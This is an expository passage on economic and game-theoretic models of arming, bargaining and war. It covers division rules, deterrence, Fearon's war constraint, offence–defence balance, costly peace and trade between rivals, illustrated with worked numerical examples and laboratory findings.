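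The split-the-surplus rule depends on what a fight would bring, but it does not restore any of this restraint when the sides are evenly matched. The damage from an extra gun then lowers both disagreement payoffs by the same amount, so the split does not change. If damage rises in proportion to guns, this ranking holds whenever m is at most 1.

The result therefore reverses because of the assumption that guns, rather than some fixed property of war, determine how much a fight destroys. This assumption seems more realistic for most weapons. Both sides still do much better by settling. Under the split-the-surplus rule, each gets 61.8 units of butter, compared with an expected 44.4 if both arm for a fight and then fight.

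Rivals can also arm more for a settlement than for a fight when damage is fixed, if they contest a fixed prize instead of their own output. In Skaperdas's version of that model, with a prize of 200 and φ = 0.5, they build 25 guns each for a fight and 50 each for a settlement that divides the prize by their odds of winning. A gun takes one unit to build in either case, but destruction halves what a rival can win with it in a fight. If they split the surplus from settling instead, they build 25 guns each, as they would for a fight.

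Smith and colleagues tested how people choose between fighting and settling when having more arms makes a fight more destructive. In a repeated game, pairs of subjects bought arms and then decided whether to split a resource or fight over it. In some treatments a fight destroyed a fixed amount, and in others it destroyed more when the subjects had more arms. Cooperation was almost a third higher when the damage depended on arms.

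Subjects also cooperated more when arms were cheap and they were better armed, which the researchers attribute to fear of a more destructive fight. This finding is weaker evidence, because cheap arms also lower the cost of keeping an armed peace, which would favour cooperation even if more arms did not make a fight more destructive.

### Rules that reward guns less

Under anarchy, rivals cannot sign a treaty on guns, but they may share an expectation about how to divide things. Skaperdas uses a family of rules that give side 1 the share

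γp + (1 − γ)/2

where γ is the weight on the odds of winning. A γ of 1 gives division by the odds, and a γ equal to φ gives the split-the-surplus rule. With m = 1 and a fixed prize of 200, each side builds 50γ guns, and since the sides are equal, each gets half the prize whatever γ is. Every reduction in γ is therefore a gain to both. If γ is 0, they always split the prize equally, and neither has any reason to arm.

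A norm can move the two sides only so far toward an equal split without guns, because each side can still fight. In the ratio form, a side with one gun would beat an unarmed rival and win the fraction φ of the 200 that survives the war. If φ were 0.8, that side could get 160 by fighting and would be unlikely to accept 100. An equal split without guns can last only if war would destroy at least half the prize. If war would destroy less, the norm can still influence which acceptable settlement the sides choose, but it cannot make them accept one that is worse than fighting.

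When rivals are dividing butter and don't mind risk, all the standard symmetric bargaining solutions give the same split. The solutions give different splits when the goods at stake have diminishing returns. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study two sides that contest a piece of land. Each side also has secure land of its own and human capital, which it can turn into guns or labour. More land raises output, but by less and less, so both sides would rather divide the contested land than gamble on winning all of it.

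Anbarci and colleagues compare three ways of dividing what the rivals are contesting. All three use the disagreement payoffs, also called the threat point. Two also use each side's ideal payoff, the most it could get while leaving its rival as well off as in a fight.

- The split-the-surplus rule gives both sides equal gains over their disagreement payoffs.
- The equal-sacrifice rule makes both sides fall short of their ideal payoffs by equal amounts.
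- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, named after two game theorists, gives each side the same fraction of the distance from its disagreement payoff to its ideal payoff.

A made-up case shows how they differ. Suppose a fight would be worth 60 to side 1, which has more guns, and 28 to side 2, and the two can reach any pair of payoffs whose squares add up to 10,000. Side 1's ideal payoff is then 96, and side 2's is 80.

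| Rule | Side 1 | Side 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 84.9 | 52.9 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 81.1 | 58.5 |
| Equal sacrifice | 78.3 | 62.3 |

Of three rules for dividing land, splitting the surplus favours the better-armed side most, so it gives each side the strongest reason to out-arm the other. Anbarci and colleagues prove that identical sides build the most guns under this rule, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each side gets half the land under all three rules, so both are better off under the rules that lead to fewer guns. Under equal sacrifice, a gun helps its owner only indirectly, by lowering the rival's ideal payoff, and it also lowers the owner's own ideal payoff by using up labour.

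Anbarci and colleagues interpret the rules as norms. Diplomats regularly condemn threats while their governments go on arming, and Article 9 of the Japanese constitution renounces even the threat of force, although Japan has armed forces. Anbarci and colleagues accept that such statements may be hypocritical, but argue that they can help sustain an expectation that threats will count for little in the final terms. If both sides share that expectation, both have less reason to arm. Skaperdas thinks this could reconcile realists in international relations, who stress military power, with constructivists, who stress shared norms.

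The argument is strongest for equals, who give up nothing by adopting the gentler rule. A much stronger side might lose more from a less favourable split than it saved on arms. In numerical examples with unequal sides, Anbarci and colleagues found that the ranking held for moderate differences but not for very large ones, where sometimes no rule was best for both sides. They also take the rule as given, and do not explain why a side that has armed would keep to a rule under which most of its advantage does not count.

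Trade can make the choice of rule matter more. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the model to rivals who can trade with each other. In that model, every rule leads to some arming if the gains from trade are small. If the gains are large, the split-the-surplus rule, the equal-sacrifice rule, or both can support peace without arms, but the Nash bargaining solution still leads to some arming.

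### Threats that cost nothing unless used

In a 1953 paper, Nash studied a game in which the players choose their own threats. Each player first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and the two threats together set the disagreement point. The players then bargain.

Suppose that A and B have $100 to divide and would split it equally if neither could harm the other. Now suppose that A can threaten an action that would cost A $10 and B $30, while B has no threat. If talks fail and A carries out its threat, the two lose $40 between them instead of gaining $100, so agreement leaves them $140 better off in total. Each gets half of this on top of its disagreement payoff, which gives A −$10 + $70 = $60 and B −$30 + $70 = $40, so A gains $10 over the equal split without carrying out its threat.

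The threat moves money from B to A but destroys none. There is still $100 to divide, because A would have paid its $10 only if the talks had failed. Anbarci and colleagues point out that threats in Nash's game change only the disagreement point, while guns in their game also change the set of possible agreements, since a side pays for its guns before the talks and has less to produce with afterwards.

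The deadweight loss of arming therefore comes from spending resources to make a threat possible, not from the threat itself. A side could bargain as in Nash's game if it could do harm with something it already owned, such as a dam upstream of its rival, but not if it first had to build a missile.

Some people dislike a free threat because it rewards whoever can do the most harm. In the forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor offers a few candidate solutions that depend less on threats, but calls the problem open.

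### Costs before the talks and costs of the fight

In the models so far, a side that has built its guns can fight without spending any more. But real armies also need fuel, ammunition and reinforcements once a war starts. *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019) separates the two kinds of spending. Each side first invests K. If there is a fight, each side also chooses an effort L, and its strength is K^α × L, where α measures how much the early investment matters. If the sides negotiate instead, they split the surplus and spend nothing on L.

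Schaller and Skaperdas compare a game in which both sides know they will bargain with one in which both know they will fight. The table shows the results of their formulas for a prize of 100, with α = 0.5 and the same costs for both sides. In the unequal case, a given amount of strength counts three times as much for the stronger side as for the weaker one, perhaps because of better technology or terrain.

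| | Equal sides, each | Stronger side | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-front spending, expecting talks | 12.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Share from talks | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Payoff from talks | 37.5 | 65.6 | 15.6 |
| Up-front spending, expecting a fight | 12.5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Further spending in the fight | 25 | 9 | 9 |
| Chance of winning | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Expected payoff from the fight | 12.5 | 72.9 | 0.1 |

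Equal sides invest the same 12.5 whether they expect to settle or to fight. As when they divide the prize according to their odds of winning, settling saves them the costs of fighting but not the cost of arming.

When the sides are unequal, the stronger one does better in a fight than in talks because its rival arms less for a fight, although the two together would get more from talks. If the weaker side expects a fight, it invests almost nothing up front, because it has little hope of winning and would still have to spend resources on the fight itself. If it expects talks, it invests as much as its rival, because doing so improves its terms and it won't have to spend anything on fighting.

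This preference exists only before either side has made its up-front investment. Once both have invested, both gain by talking, so the stronger side must commit in advance to fighting. Schaller and Skaperdas mention burning one's bridges as a way to do this, but they do not model how a side would do so or why its rival would believe the commitment. They also find that if the weaker side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the stronger side almost always prefers to fight.

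The three experiments reviewed give only mixed support to the prediction that greater inequality leads to more conflict. In one, it did not. In another, it led to somewhat more conflict, but less than the theory predicted. In the third, it led to more conflict when the subjects bargained freely over the split, but not when the experimenters set it. None of the experiments tested up-front investment.

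### Paying a rival not to fight

If arming is wasteful, one side could try to buy the other off before either has spent anything on arms. *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) tested this in the laboratory with a prize of 60 and three treatments.

In the baseline, two subjects competed for the prize, and each one's chance of winning was proportional to their spending. In equilibrium each would spend 15 and expect to net 15. In the binding treatment, one subject (the proposer) could first offer the other (the responder) a payment. If the responder accepted, the proposer kept the rest of the prize and there was no contest. In the non-binding treatment, the responder could take the money and compete anyway.

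The theory predicts that a responder who expects 15 from the contest will accept a binding offer of 15, which leaves the proposer with 45. If the responder can still compete after taking the payment, the theory predicts that they always will. The proposer should therefore offer nothing, and the contest should be as wasteful as in the baseline.

Binding offers reduced the cost of conflict, but responders turned down about 30 per cent of them, and proposers offered much more equal splits than predicted. Money alone does not easily explain the refusals, because a pair that overspent by the median in Sheremeta's survey would net only about 4 each from the contest. Kimbrough and Sheremeta compare the binding treatment to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People in that game often reject low offers, apparently because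 they find them unfair.

Non-binding offers, which nobody could enforce, also reduced spending, though less than binding ones did. Avoided contests accounted for 87 per cent of the savings with binding offers, but only 39 per cent with non-binding offers. The other 61 per cent came from subjects spending less in the contests that still took place.

In their 2014 follow-up, *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta again used non-binding offers but had some subjects earn the role of proposer or responder instead of getting it at random. Subjects who earned their roles were 44 per cent more likely to avoid conflict, and the proposers among them made consistently larger offers. A shared sense of who deserves what can evidently substitute in part for an enforceable contract, at least when the stakes are small.

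These subjects made their offers before spending anything, but in the two-stage game both sides arm before they negotiate. Kimbrough and Sheremeta warn that their theoretical results might change if the players armed first. An early offer makes arming unnecessary if the other side accepts it and keeps its word, whereas an offer made after both sides have armed can save only the cost of the fight.

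## Arms that deter attack

Arms can be worth their cost even if they never win their owner a larger share, because they can protect what the owner already has by making a rival's attack unprofitable. Governments usually defend their military budgets this way, and an army that exists only to deter seems to give nobody reason to worry.

In the $100 example, suppose that the two sides already hold $50 each and could leave things as they are. If neither has guns, or both do, war is worth $30 to each, and neither attacks. If A alone has guns, war is worth $55 to A and $5 to B. Even if A bought the guns only for safety, it would now gain by attacking, so B must either arm or hand over part of its $50. The same guns deter B, threaten B and improve A's terms, because they raise A's odds of winning and lower B's.

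Soldiers, tanks and aircraft can lower an attacker's chances and also make their owner better at attacking. Fortresses and minefields are partial exceptions, since they lower an attacker's chances but add little to their owner's ability to attack.

### Why patience cuts both ways

Many people hope that rivals who face each other year after year will learn to disarm. Fearon (2011) recounts in *Arming and Arms Races* that political scientists have often modelled arms control as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both lose if both do.

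Suppose that the two sides play the $100 example every year. Each stays unarmed as long as the other does, and arms for good if the other cheats. Let the shadow of the future, λ, be the weight that a side puts on next year's money relative to this year's. Cheating gains a side $15 once ($65 instead of $50) and loses it $10 in every later year ($40 instead of $50). The later losses are worth 10λ/(1 − λ) today, so cheating doesn't pay if

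10λ/(1 − λ) ≥ 15, which means λ ≥ 0.6

But this calculation leaves out the possibility of attack, which is one of Fearon's objections to such models. Suppose a war would end the rivalry, and the winner would then collect the whole $100 every year without needing guns. If one side arms and attacks an unarmed rival, it expects $45 this year ($75 from the fight, minus $20 for the war and $10 for the guns) and $75 in each later year. Staying unarmed would give it $50 a year, so by attacking it loses $5 now and gains $25 a year afterwards, which is worth doing if λ is above 1/6.

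Any side patient enough to keep the agreement is therefore also patient enough to prefer conquest. A side that values the future more gives more weight to the punishment for cheating, but also to the reward for conquest, most of which comes later.

### Peace when states take turns

Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, studies how states deter such attacks. In his model, two states divide their resources between guns and butter, with no final year. As Jackson and Morelli (2007) describe it in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, the states take turns adjusting their arms and deciding whether to attack, and the other state's guns stay fixed during each turn. Neither state attacks if, on each of its turns, living beside the rival's current arsenal is worth at least as much to it as the best attack it could mount.

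A small example with this order of moves shows what the condition requires. Each side has 100 units of resources a year. An attacker needs three times the defender's guns for an even chance of winning (m = 1 and ψ = 1/4 for the attacker). The loser gets nothing. The winner gets 120 units a year from then on, which is 60 per cent of what the two sides had between them, and never needs guns again. If both hold G guns in peacetime, and an attacker would raise its own to G′, neither attacks as long as

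(100 − G)/(1 − λ) ≥ 100 − G′ + [λ/(1 − λ)] × 120 × G′/(G′ + 3G)

for every G′ up to 100. The left side is the value of peace. The right side is the butter left over in the year of mobilisation, plus the expected rewards of victory. The smallest arsenal that deters depends heavily on λ:

| Shadow of the future λ | Guns each side needs | Guns in the most tempting attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 |
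| 0.8 | 1.5 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 11.3 | 100 |

Each side holds just enough guns to leave its rival indifferent between attacking and doing nothing. More guns would be wasted, because here they don't win a share of anything in peacetime. If a side held fewer, its rival would attack on its next turn.

Guns rise with λ because an attacker gives up butter now and collects the rewards of victory later. They also rise with λ in an example from Jackson and Morelli, where sides that are certain of war build guns in proportion to λ/(1 − λ). But Fearon finds that patience can either raise or lower the level of arms when weapons accumulate from year to year.

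Powell proves that, under certain conditions, an equilibrium exists in which neither state attacks. One pair of peaceful payoffs is better for both states than any other, and a unique peaceful Markov perfect equilibrium yields it. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, the states' choices depend only on the present situation, not on how they reached it. The states can therefore stay at peace without trust or a memory of past cooperation, but they must keep paying for arms.

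### The war constraint

The two states in Powell's model have nothing to negotiate over. In his 2018 model, Fearon adds a set of disputed issues, such as fishing rights or influence over a third country, and lets arms affect how the states resolve them. Arms then have a peacetime use, and both states could gain from limiting them together.

Now the two sides in the example also have issues worth 80 units a year to divide, and they choose their guns at the same time. If they divide the issues in proportion to their guns, they are in the fixed-prize contest. Each holds 20 guns and gets 100 + 40 − 20 = 120 units a year. If both disarmed and split the issues evenly, each would get 140. Because they meet every year, each can threaten to resume the arms race if the other cheats. If neither could conquer the other, this threat could keep patient sides at zero guns.

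Conquest sets a limit, which Fearon calls the war constraint. Arms cannot fall so low that a side would rather mobilise and attack than live with the status quo. Suppose that victory brings 168 units a year, again 60 per cent of the total. For sides that care about later years almost as much as this one, a single year without butter hardly matters, so an attacker would put all 100 of its units into guns. The constraint is then

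140 − G ≥ 168 × 100/(100 + 3G)

If neither side has guns, each gets 140 from peace but would get 168 from an assured victory, so complete disarmament fails to deter attack. Deterrence requires at least 9.6 guns on each side.

Above that level, the threat to resume the arms race works well. If both sides hold 9.6 guns, a side that cheats by building 18 gains about 4 units once and loses about 10 in every later year. But the threat does not deter a side that means to conquer, since a successful conquest leaves no rival to race against.

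Each side needs 9.6 guns to deter attack partly because arming reduces the value of peace. Only 6.7 guns would be needed if peace remained worth 140. But a rival that also holds 6.7 guns gets only 133.3 from peace, so it has less to lose by attacking, and deterring it takes 8.7 guns. When both sides hold 8.7, peace is worth 131.3 and deterrence takes 9.3. The requirement eventually levels off at 9.6, more than two fifths above the original 6.7.

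Fearon contrasts this with the usual argument about the security dilemma, in which states arm because they are unsure about one another's intentions, even though each wants only to keep what it has. In the example, each side knows exactly what the other wants and how it will behave, yet each still gives up almost 10 units a year, so better information about intentions would not recover any of that loss.

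A difference in ambition can leave the less ambitious side better armed. Suppose victory is worth 180 to side 1 but still 168 to side 2, and they still split the issues evenly. Side 2 now needs 13.1 guns to deter side 1. Those guns make peace worth less to side 2, so side 1 also needs more guns than before, but only 10.8. Fearon sees a parallel with David Lake's argument that democracies may be "powerful pacifists", with strong armies and little interest in conquest, although Lake's mechanism is different.

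The example fits a broader pattern in Fearon's model. When states compete over issues and choose their arms simultaneously, a state's arms level "tends to increase" if its rival comes to value territory more, according to the revised wording in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy—CORRIGENDUM* (Fearon, 2018).

### Doves, hawks and deterrents

Choosing arms simultaneously causes more problems in Jackson and Morelli's model. Both countries choose their arms, see each other's choices, and then decide whether to go to war. As in Powell's equilibrium, neither country's actions depend on what happened in earlier years.

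The formulas give three outcomes, depending on how costly war is. Suppose each country has 100 units a year, m is 1 and λ is 0.5. The winner of a war takes half the loser's future resources, and the loser keeps nothing. If war also costs each side at least 50 units, neither arms and neither attacks. If it costs 12.5 or less, both build 37.5 guns and fight at once. Between those two levels, there is some chance of war every year, and the countries' arms levels vary unpredictably.

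No fixed level of arms lasts in this middle range. If both countries are heavily armed, neither wants a war, so either can trim its arsenal slightly without provoking one. If both are lightly armed, either can gain by arming heavily and attacking. Jackson and Morelli show that three kinds of arms level must then occur:

- A dove level is so low that the country never attacks but sometimes suffers attack.
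- A hawk level is high enough that the country sometimes attacks and never suffers attack.
- A deterrent level is high enough to discourage a hawk, but a country would not choose it if all its rivals had fewer arms.

A mix of high and low arms cannot last without a middle level that deters attack. Suppose that countries chose only between high and low arms, and that highly armed countries, or hawks, attacked any lightly armed one. If high arms did worse than low arms against a lightly armed rival, countries would choose them only for protection, which would make them deterrents. High arms that are not deterrents must therefore do at least as well as low arms against such a rival. Their advantage is even greater against a highly armed rival, because they improve the odds by as much and also avoid a war. Every country would then choose high arms. A middle level prevents this because hawks gain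 less when some of their rivals are not worth attacking.

Jackson and Morelli suggest two ways to interpret a mixed strategy, in which a government chooses the size of its army at random. Rivals may be unable to predict one another's decisions, or the mixture may describe many countries, each with a steady but different policy.

They also ask what happens if the countries may be able to sign a binding settlement after arming, in which a dove pays a hawk just enough not to attack. In a version with three fixed levels of arms, a better chance of settlement means fewer wars overall, but it also leads more countries to choose hawk levels and fewer to choose deterrent ones, and war becomes more likely whenever no settlement is available. Total welfare doesn't change until settlement is so likely that no country chooses a deterrent level.

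A country armed at the deterrent level has peace with or without a settlement, so the chance of settlement doesn't affect its payoff. In equilibrium, the other arms levels must give the same payoff, or countries would stop choosing them. Countries therefore spend everything they save by fighting less on extra arms. Jackson and Morelli find that records of wars and armaments from 1816 to 2000 match the predicted changes in war and arms levels, but this is weak support because so much else changed over that period.

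They describe war as inevitable, outside the extreme cases, if part of one country's military is not yet fixed when the other responds. The states in Powell's model avoid war by taking turns. But the conclusion also depends on the countries having no memory, so a country that cuts or builds up its arsenal one year faces no penalty for it the next. Real governments remember, and they can discourage such moves with threats like the one to resume an arms race.

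### When attack becomes easier

The amount of arms needed to deter an attack depends on the offence–defence balance. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe use the term for everything, other than the amount of arms, that helps attackers relative to defenders. Better siege weapons help attackers, as did the German decision to group tanks in independent divisions that could race ahead of the infantry. Several layers of defence, all of which an attacker must break through, help defenders.

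Bressler and colleagues extend Fearon's 2018 model from peace to war and find that states' welfare follows a U shape as attack becomes easier. Most earlier writers argued that it falls. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few guns are enough to deter attack. As attack becomes easier, they must spend more and more to keep the peace, and eventually they go to war. Any further advantage for offence then makes them better off, though not as well off as under a strong defence.

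This second half of the U has two causes. Once attackers have the advantage, the outcome depends more on who attacks and less on an extra gun, so both sides build fewer guns, as they do in a biased contest over a fixed prize. Wars also become shorter and cheaper because fewer of them reach a stalemate.

Bressler and colleagues point to Japan, where hundreds of warlords fought from about 1467 to 1600 and none could hold much territory. New weapons and military organisation then made large conquests possible, and unification brought more than two centuries of peace. In China, the ruler of Qin ended another long period of warring states in a campaign of only nine years.

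These cases show that conquest can end a long and costly rivalry, but both became famous because they ended in lasting unions. The model also uses a state's expected payoff before a war, which is an average of winning everything and getting nothing. Bressler and colleagues urge caution too. Leaders have often overestimated how easy an attack would be, as Austria-Hungary did in Serbia in 1914 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980. States that can unite by agreement also no longer need to arm against each other, and they avoid the war.

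### How low restraint can go

The offence–defence balance and the speed of mobilisation together determine how far repeated dealings can reduce arms. The next table shows the fewest guns each side must hold to deter an attack, for the same two patient sides with issues worth 80 units a year. Each row gives the ratio of attacker's to defender's guns at which an attacker has even odds, and each column gives the number of guns a rival could assemble before the other side reacts.

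| Force ratio for even odds | 50 guns before a reaction | 100 guns | 150 guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 20 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 20 | No level deters |
| 1 | 20 | No level deters | No level deters |

Where the entry is below 20, the threat of a renewed arms race can keep both sides to fewer guns than they would otherwise build. Where it is 20, deterring attack alone requires as many guns as the race over the issues, so neither side gains from restraint. In the remaining cells, each added gun either lowers the value of peace faster than it discourages attack or discourages attack too little to matter.

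A ratio below 1 would make striking first an advantage. If an attacker needed only half the defender's guns for even odds, no arsenal would deter a rival that could assemble 50. But slow mobilisation can make up for a weak defence. Sides with no defensive advantage can still deter each other if neither can assemble more than 50 guns before the other notices and responds.

Weapons that last lead to a similar rule. In Fearon's 2011 model, each side can add one unit of arms per period to a stock that never wears out, and an attacker wins if its stock is at least f times the defender's. The sides build until one more unit, added while the other stands still, would no longer be enough to win. With a units each, this requires

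(a + 1)/a < f, and therefore a > 1/(f − 1)

Both sides stop arming at one unit each if f is 3, at two if f is 2 and at eleven if f is 1.1. If a side could add k units before its rival responded, each side's stock would have to exceed k/(f − 1), so doubling the possible head start roughly doubles the arms both sides need. If f is 1, they keep building forever and never attack.

By the same arithmetic, very low stocks are fragile, because one extra missile gives a side a 50 per cent lead when both have two, but only a 5 per cent lead when both have twenty. Fearon finds that the earlier one side departs from the expected build-up, the greater the risk of war. Rivals reducing large stocks would presumably face the same danger near the end of the reductions.

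Protection that a side doesn't have to build, such as mountains or a hostile population, can replace guns at a better rate than one for one. In the table's case of a force ratio of 3 and 100 guns, if this protection is worth 5 guns to whoever is defending, each side needs only 2.3 guns instead of 9.6. If it is worth 6.7 guns, neither side needs any guns, because peace is still worth the full 140 and the feedback never starts.

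## When armed peace breaks down and when arms are unnecessary

Deterrence keeps two rivals at peace only while both keep paying for arms. Under anarchy, they can settle how to divide what they dispute now, but neither can bind itself to next year's division or to a limit on arms, so both must arm again each time the settlement is renewed. Victory in a war may end the rivalry and the need to arm. Two sides that know everything about each other may therefore fight because repeatedly arming to keep the peace costs too much.

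### A war to end arming

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show how armed peace can break down in a model with two periods. Each period brings a fixed prize worth 2R, and guns cost one unit each. Both sides arm, then either fight or settle by splitting the surplus. If they settle in the first period, they must arm and bargain again in the second. If they fight, a fraction φ of both periods' prizes survives. The winner takes all of it and the loser drops out, so the winner needs no guns in the second period.

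In the second period there is no future left to fight over, so the sides settle to avoid the destruction. Each builds φmR/2 guns for the talks and ends up with (1 − φm/2)R. In the first period, once two equal sides have built their guns, each compares two totals:

Settling: R + λ(1 − φm/2)R

Fighting: φ(1 + λ)R

Both prefer war if

φ > (1 + λ)/(1 + λ + λm/2)

Suppose R = 100, m = 1, λ = 1 and a war would destroy a tenth of the prize. Settling gives each side 100 now and 55 later, or 155 in total. Fighting gives each side an even chance of winning 360 over the two periods, or 180 on average. War would destroy 40 of the 400 units at stake, while peace would use up 90 in second-period guns. Dividing the first prize differently would not prevent war, because the two sides would share only 310 units in peace, compared with the 360 that survive a war.

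The next table gives the surviving fraction above which both sides prefer war.

| Shadow of the future λ | m = 0.5 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Rivals who care more about the future find war more attractive, because the savings on arms from winning all come later. More decisive weapons also make war more attractive, because they lead rivals to spend more on arms in peacetime, which increases the savings from winning.

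With only two periods, war still has to be fairly cheap. If the rivalry never ends and war permanently damages the prize, the same reasoning gives

φ > 1/(1 + λm/(2(1 − λ)))

With m = 1, the threshold is 0.67 at λ = 0.5 and only 0.33 at λ = 0.8. At λ = 0.8, both sides would fight even if war destroyed 60 per cent of every future prize. Because a fight would decide who gets every future prize, guns matter so much in each year's talks that the two sides together would spend the entire prize on them.

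McBride and Skaperdas tested the effect of the shadow of the future in a laboratory experiment published in 2014. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite it as evidence that settlement becomes less likely as the future matters more. The experiment can show that people respond to the prospect of being rid of a rival, but not how often that prospect exists in real wars.

### What victory has to achieve

The model makes victory more valuable than it usually is, because the loser disappears, nobody takes its place, and the winner doesn't have to garrison what it has won. Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume this for convenience. They say the logic holds in more general models as long as the loser ends the war with sufficiently few resources compared with the winner. They also mention a version by McBride and Skaperdas in which a side must win several battles before the rivalry ends.

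Whether the sides prefer war depends on whether the loser can recover. In a modified version of the example, the loser might recover fully, and both sides would then have to arm and bargain again in the second period over whatever the war left. With m = 1 and λ = 1, a 50 per cent chance of recovery raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.88. If recovery is certain, the sides never prefer war, since it destroys part of the prize and saves almost nothing on guns. A state with several rivals is in a similar position, because it must stay armed against the others after defeating one.

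The comparison also assumes that neither side minds risk. In the example, settling gives each side a guaranteed 155 once the first guns exist, while fighting gives an even chance of 360 or nothing. A side that values x units at √x would prefer any guaranteed amount above 90 to that gamble, so it would settle. The people who decide on a war may be less cautious, especially if others bear most of the losses.

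### Costly peace

Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, turns the argument into a general explanation for war, which he calls costly peace. Most bargaining models assume that only fighting destroys value. If rivals also lose something by staying at peace, a deal that both prefer to war may not exist.

In the $100 example, war costs $40 in total, so each side expects $30 from fighting. If keeping the peace would cost them $50 in future spending on guns, they would have only $50 to divide, which is too little to give both sides $30. They can therefore go to war even if neither has private information or fears that the other is growing stronger.

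Coe considers two sources of cost besides arming. Outsiders may impose sanctions that last until one side falls, which he thinks explains the civil conflicts in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1990–91. One side may also live off the other's output and so discourage the other from producing, which is how he interprets the American War of Independence. He cites a related model by Slantchev in which a state that has borrowed to arm may fight because peace would leave it with the debt to repay.

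Coe's example of arming is the American war against Iraq that began in 2003. For the previous decade, the United States and its allies had contained Iraq with sanctions, nearby bases, no-fly zones, weapons inspections and occasional strikes. In his model, containment improves America's chances in a new war, makes that war less costly and slows any Iraqi nuclear programme, but it is costly to both countries in every period. War follows once continued containment is expected to cost more than fighting.

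A more familiar explanation is that the United States attacked before Iraq could acquire nuclear weapons and shift the balance of power. Coe leaves little room for this by assuming that, under containment, Iraq's chance of success stays limited however long it keeps trying. He notes in defence of this assumption that even strong American advocates of war thought containment could hold the programme in check if Washington did what was needed to sustain it. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because the money spent on containment was partly meant to prevent such a shift. Coe's account also depends on what leaders expected the war to cost, so it could fit even a ruinous war if they had underestimated the cost.

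If two rivals agreed not to arm, they would have peace without spending on arms, and both would be better off than under an arms race or a war. Coe argues that private information or the inability to make binding promises gets in the way of such an agreement, just as it gets in the way of an agreement not to fight. These obstacles make some loss likely, and whether it comes from arming or from war depends on which loss would be smaller.

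This reply is sound, but it means costly peace depends more on the older explanations than the label suggests. Costly peace explains why rivals would choose war over a long armed standoff, but not why they cannot have peace without arms. Rivals who meet repeatedly may manage to limit their arms, but Fearon's war constraint sets a minimum level, so some of the cost of arming remains unless they can enforce a contract.

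Preventing a war may therefore leave the rivals worse off. Suppose outsiders raise the total cost of war in the $100 example from $40 to $60. War would now leave only $40, so the sides keep the peace and divide $50. The original war would have left them $60. Coe concludes that making war more expensive helps such rivals only if it also makes peace cheap enough.

### When a surprise attack pays

Going to war to avoid arming later does not always leave rivals better off, even on average. Garfinkel and Syropoulos study two countries that put everything they don't use for guns into a common pool. In each of two periods, the countries can divide the pool in proportion to their odds of winning instead of fighting. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes everything that survives and needs no guns in the second.

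Suppose that each country has 100 units per period, m and λ are both 1, war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and the countries gain nothing from trade. Their formulas give the following results:

| First-period plan | Guns | Average payoff per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both arm for a settlement | 50 each | 50 each |
| One secretly arms to attack | 91 against 50 | 67 for the attacker, 37 for its rival |
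| Both arm for war | 100 each | 40 each |

Both countries prefer armed peace to a war both have prepared for. But if one arms for a settlement, the other can do better by arming more heavily and attacking. Even if both stop at 50 guns, each would rather fight, since fighting is worth 120 over the two periods and settling is worth 100. Each country expects this, so both put everything into guns and fight. They end up with less than armed peace would have given them, unlike the sides in the $100 example, which gain from fighting.

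Peace is a stable equilibrium in this model only if both countries prefer it to war and neither can gain by preparing an attack. If war is destructive enough, peace is stable however resources are distributed between them. Without gains from trade, this requires war to destroy at least 40 per cent of what is at stake if λ is 1, and at least 29 per cent if λ is 0.5.

When war is less destructive, a very uneven distribution of resources can make armed peace more stable. A poor country can't build many guns, so its rich rival doesn't need many either and would save little by eliminating it. With 190 units of resources against 10, and everything else as in the table, the poor country turns all 10 into guns and the rich one builds about 35. Together they hold about 45 guns instead of 100, and neither gains by attacking. But the inequality must be extreme. In this example, the poorer country can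 have no more than about 8 per cent of total resources.

A small country may even gain from an armed settlement, through the paradox of power. The country with 10 units gets about 35 in each period. If rich countries could protect most of what they produce, their weaker neighbours would have much less to gain from such a settlement.

### Trade between rivals

According to the liberal peace hypothesis, countries that trade a lot have more to lose from war, so they should fight less. The evidence that Garfinkel and Syropoulos review is mixed. Oneal and Russett found that interdependent countries were less likely to go to war, while Barbieri found no significant relationship.

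The hypothesis also leaves out how trade affects arming. In a model with trade, each country makes a distinct product, and people need both products to get the most out of their resources. If one country takes more of the common pool of resources, its rival has less to make goods with, and those goods become more expensive. A country therefore gains less from arming against a trading partner.

How much countries gain from trade depends on θ, which measures how easily one country's product can replace the other's. If θ is 1, the products are interchangeable and trade is useless. For two equal countries with 100 units each, the formulas give:

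| Substitutability θ | Trade multiplies consumption by | Guns each in armed peace | Consumption in armed peace | Consumption without arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 44 | 66 | 119 |
| 0.61 | 1.54 | 38 | 96 | 154 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33 | 133 | 200 |

Peace in the third row is only just stable if war destroys nothing and λ is 1. Trade that raises consumption by about 54 per cent can therefore sustain peace without the threat of destruction, but each country still spends 38 units on guns.

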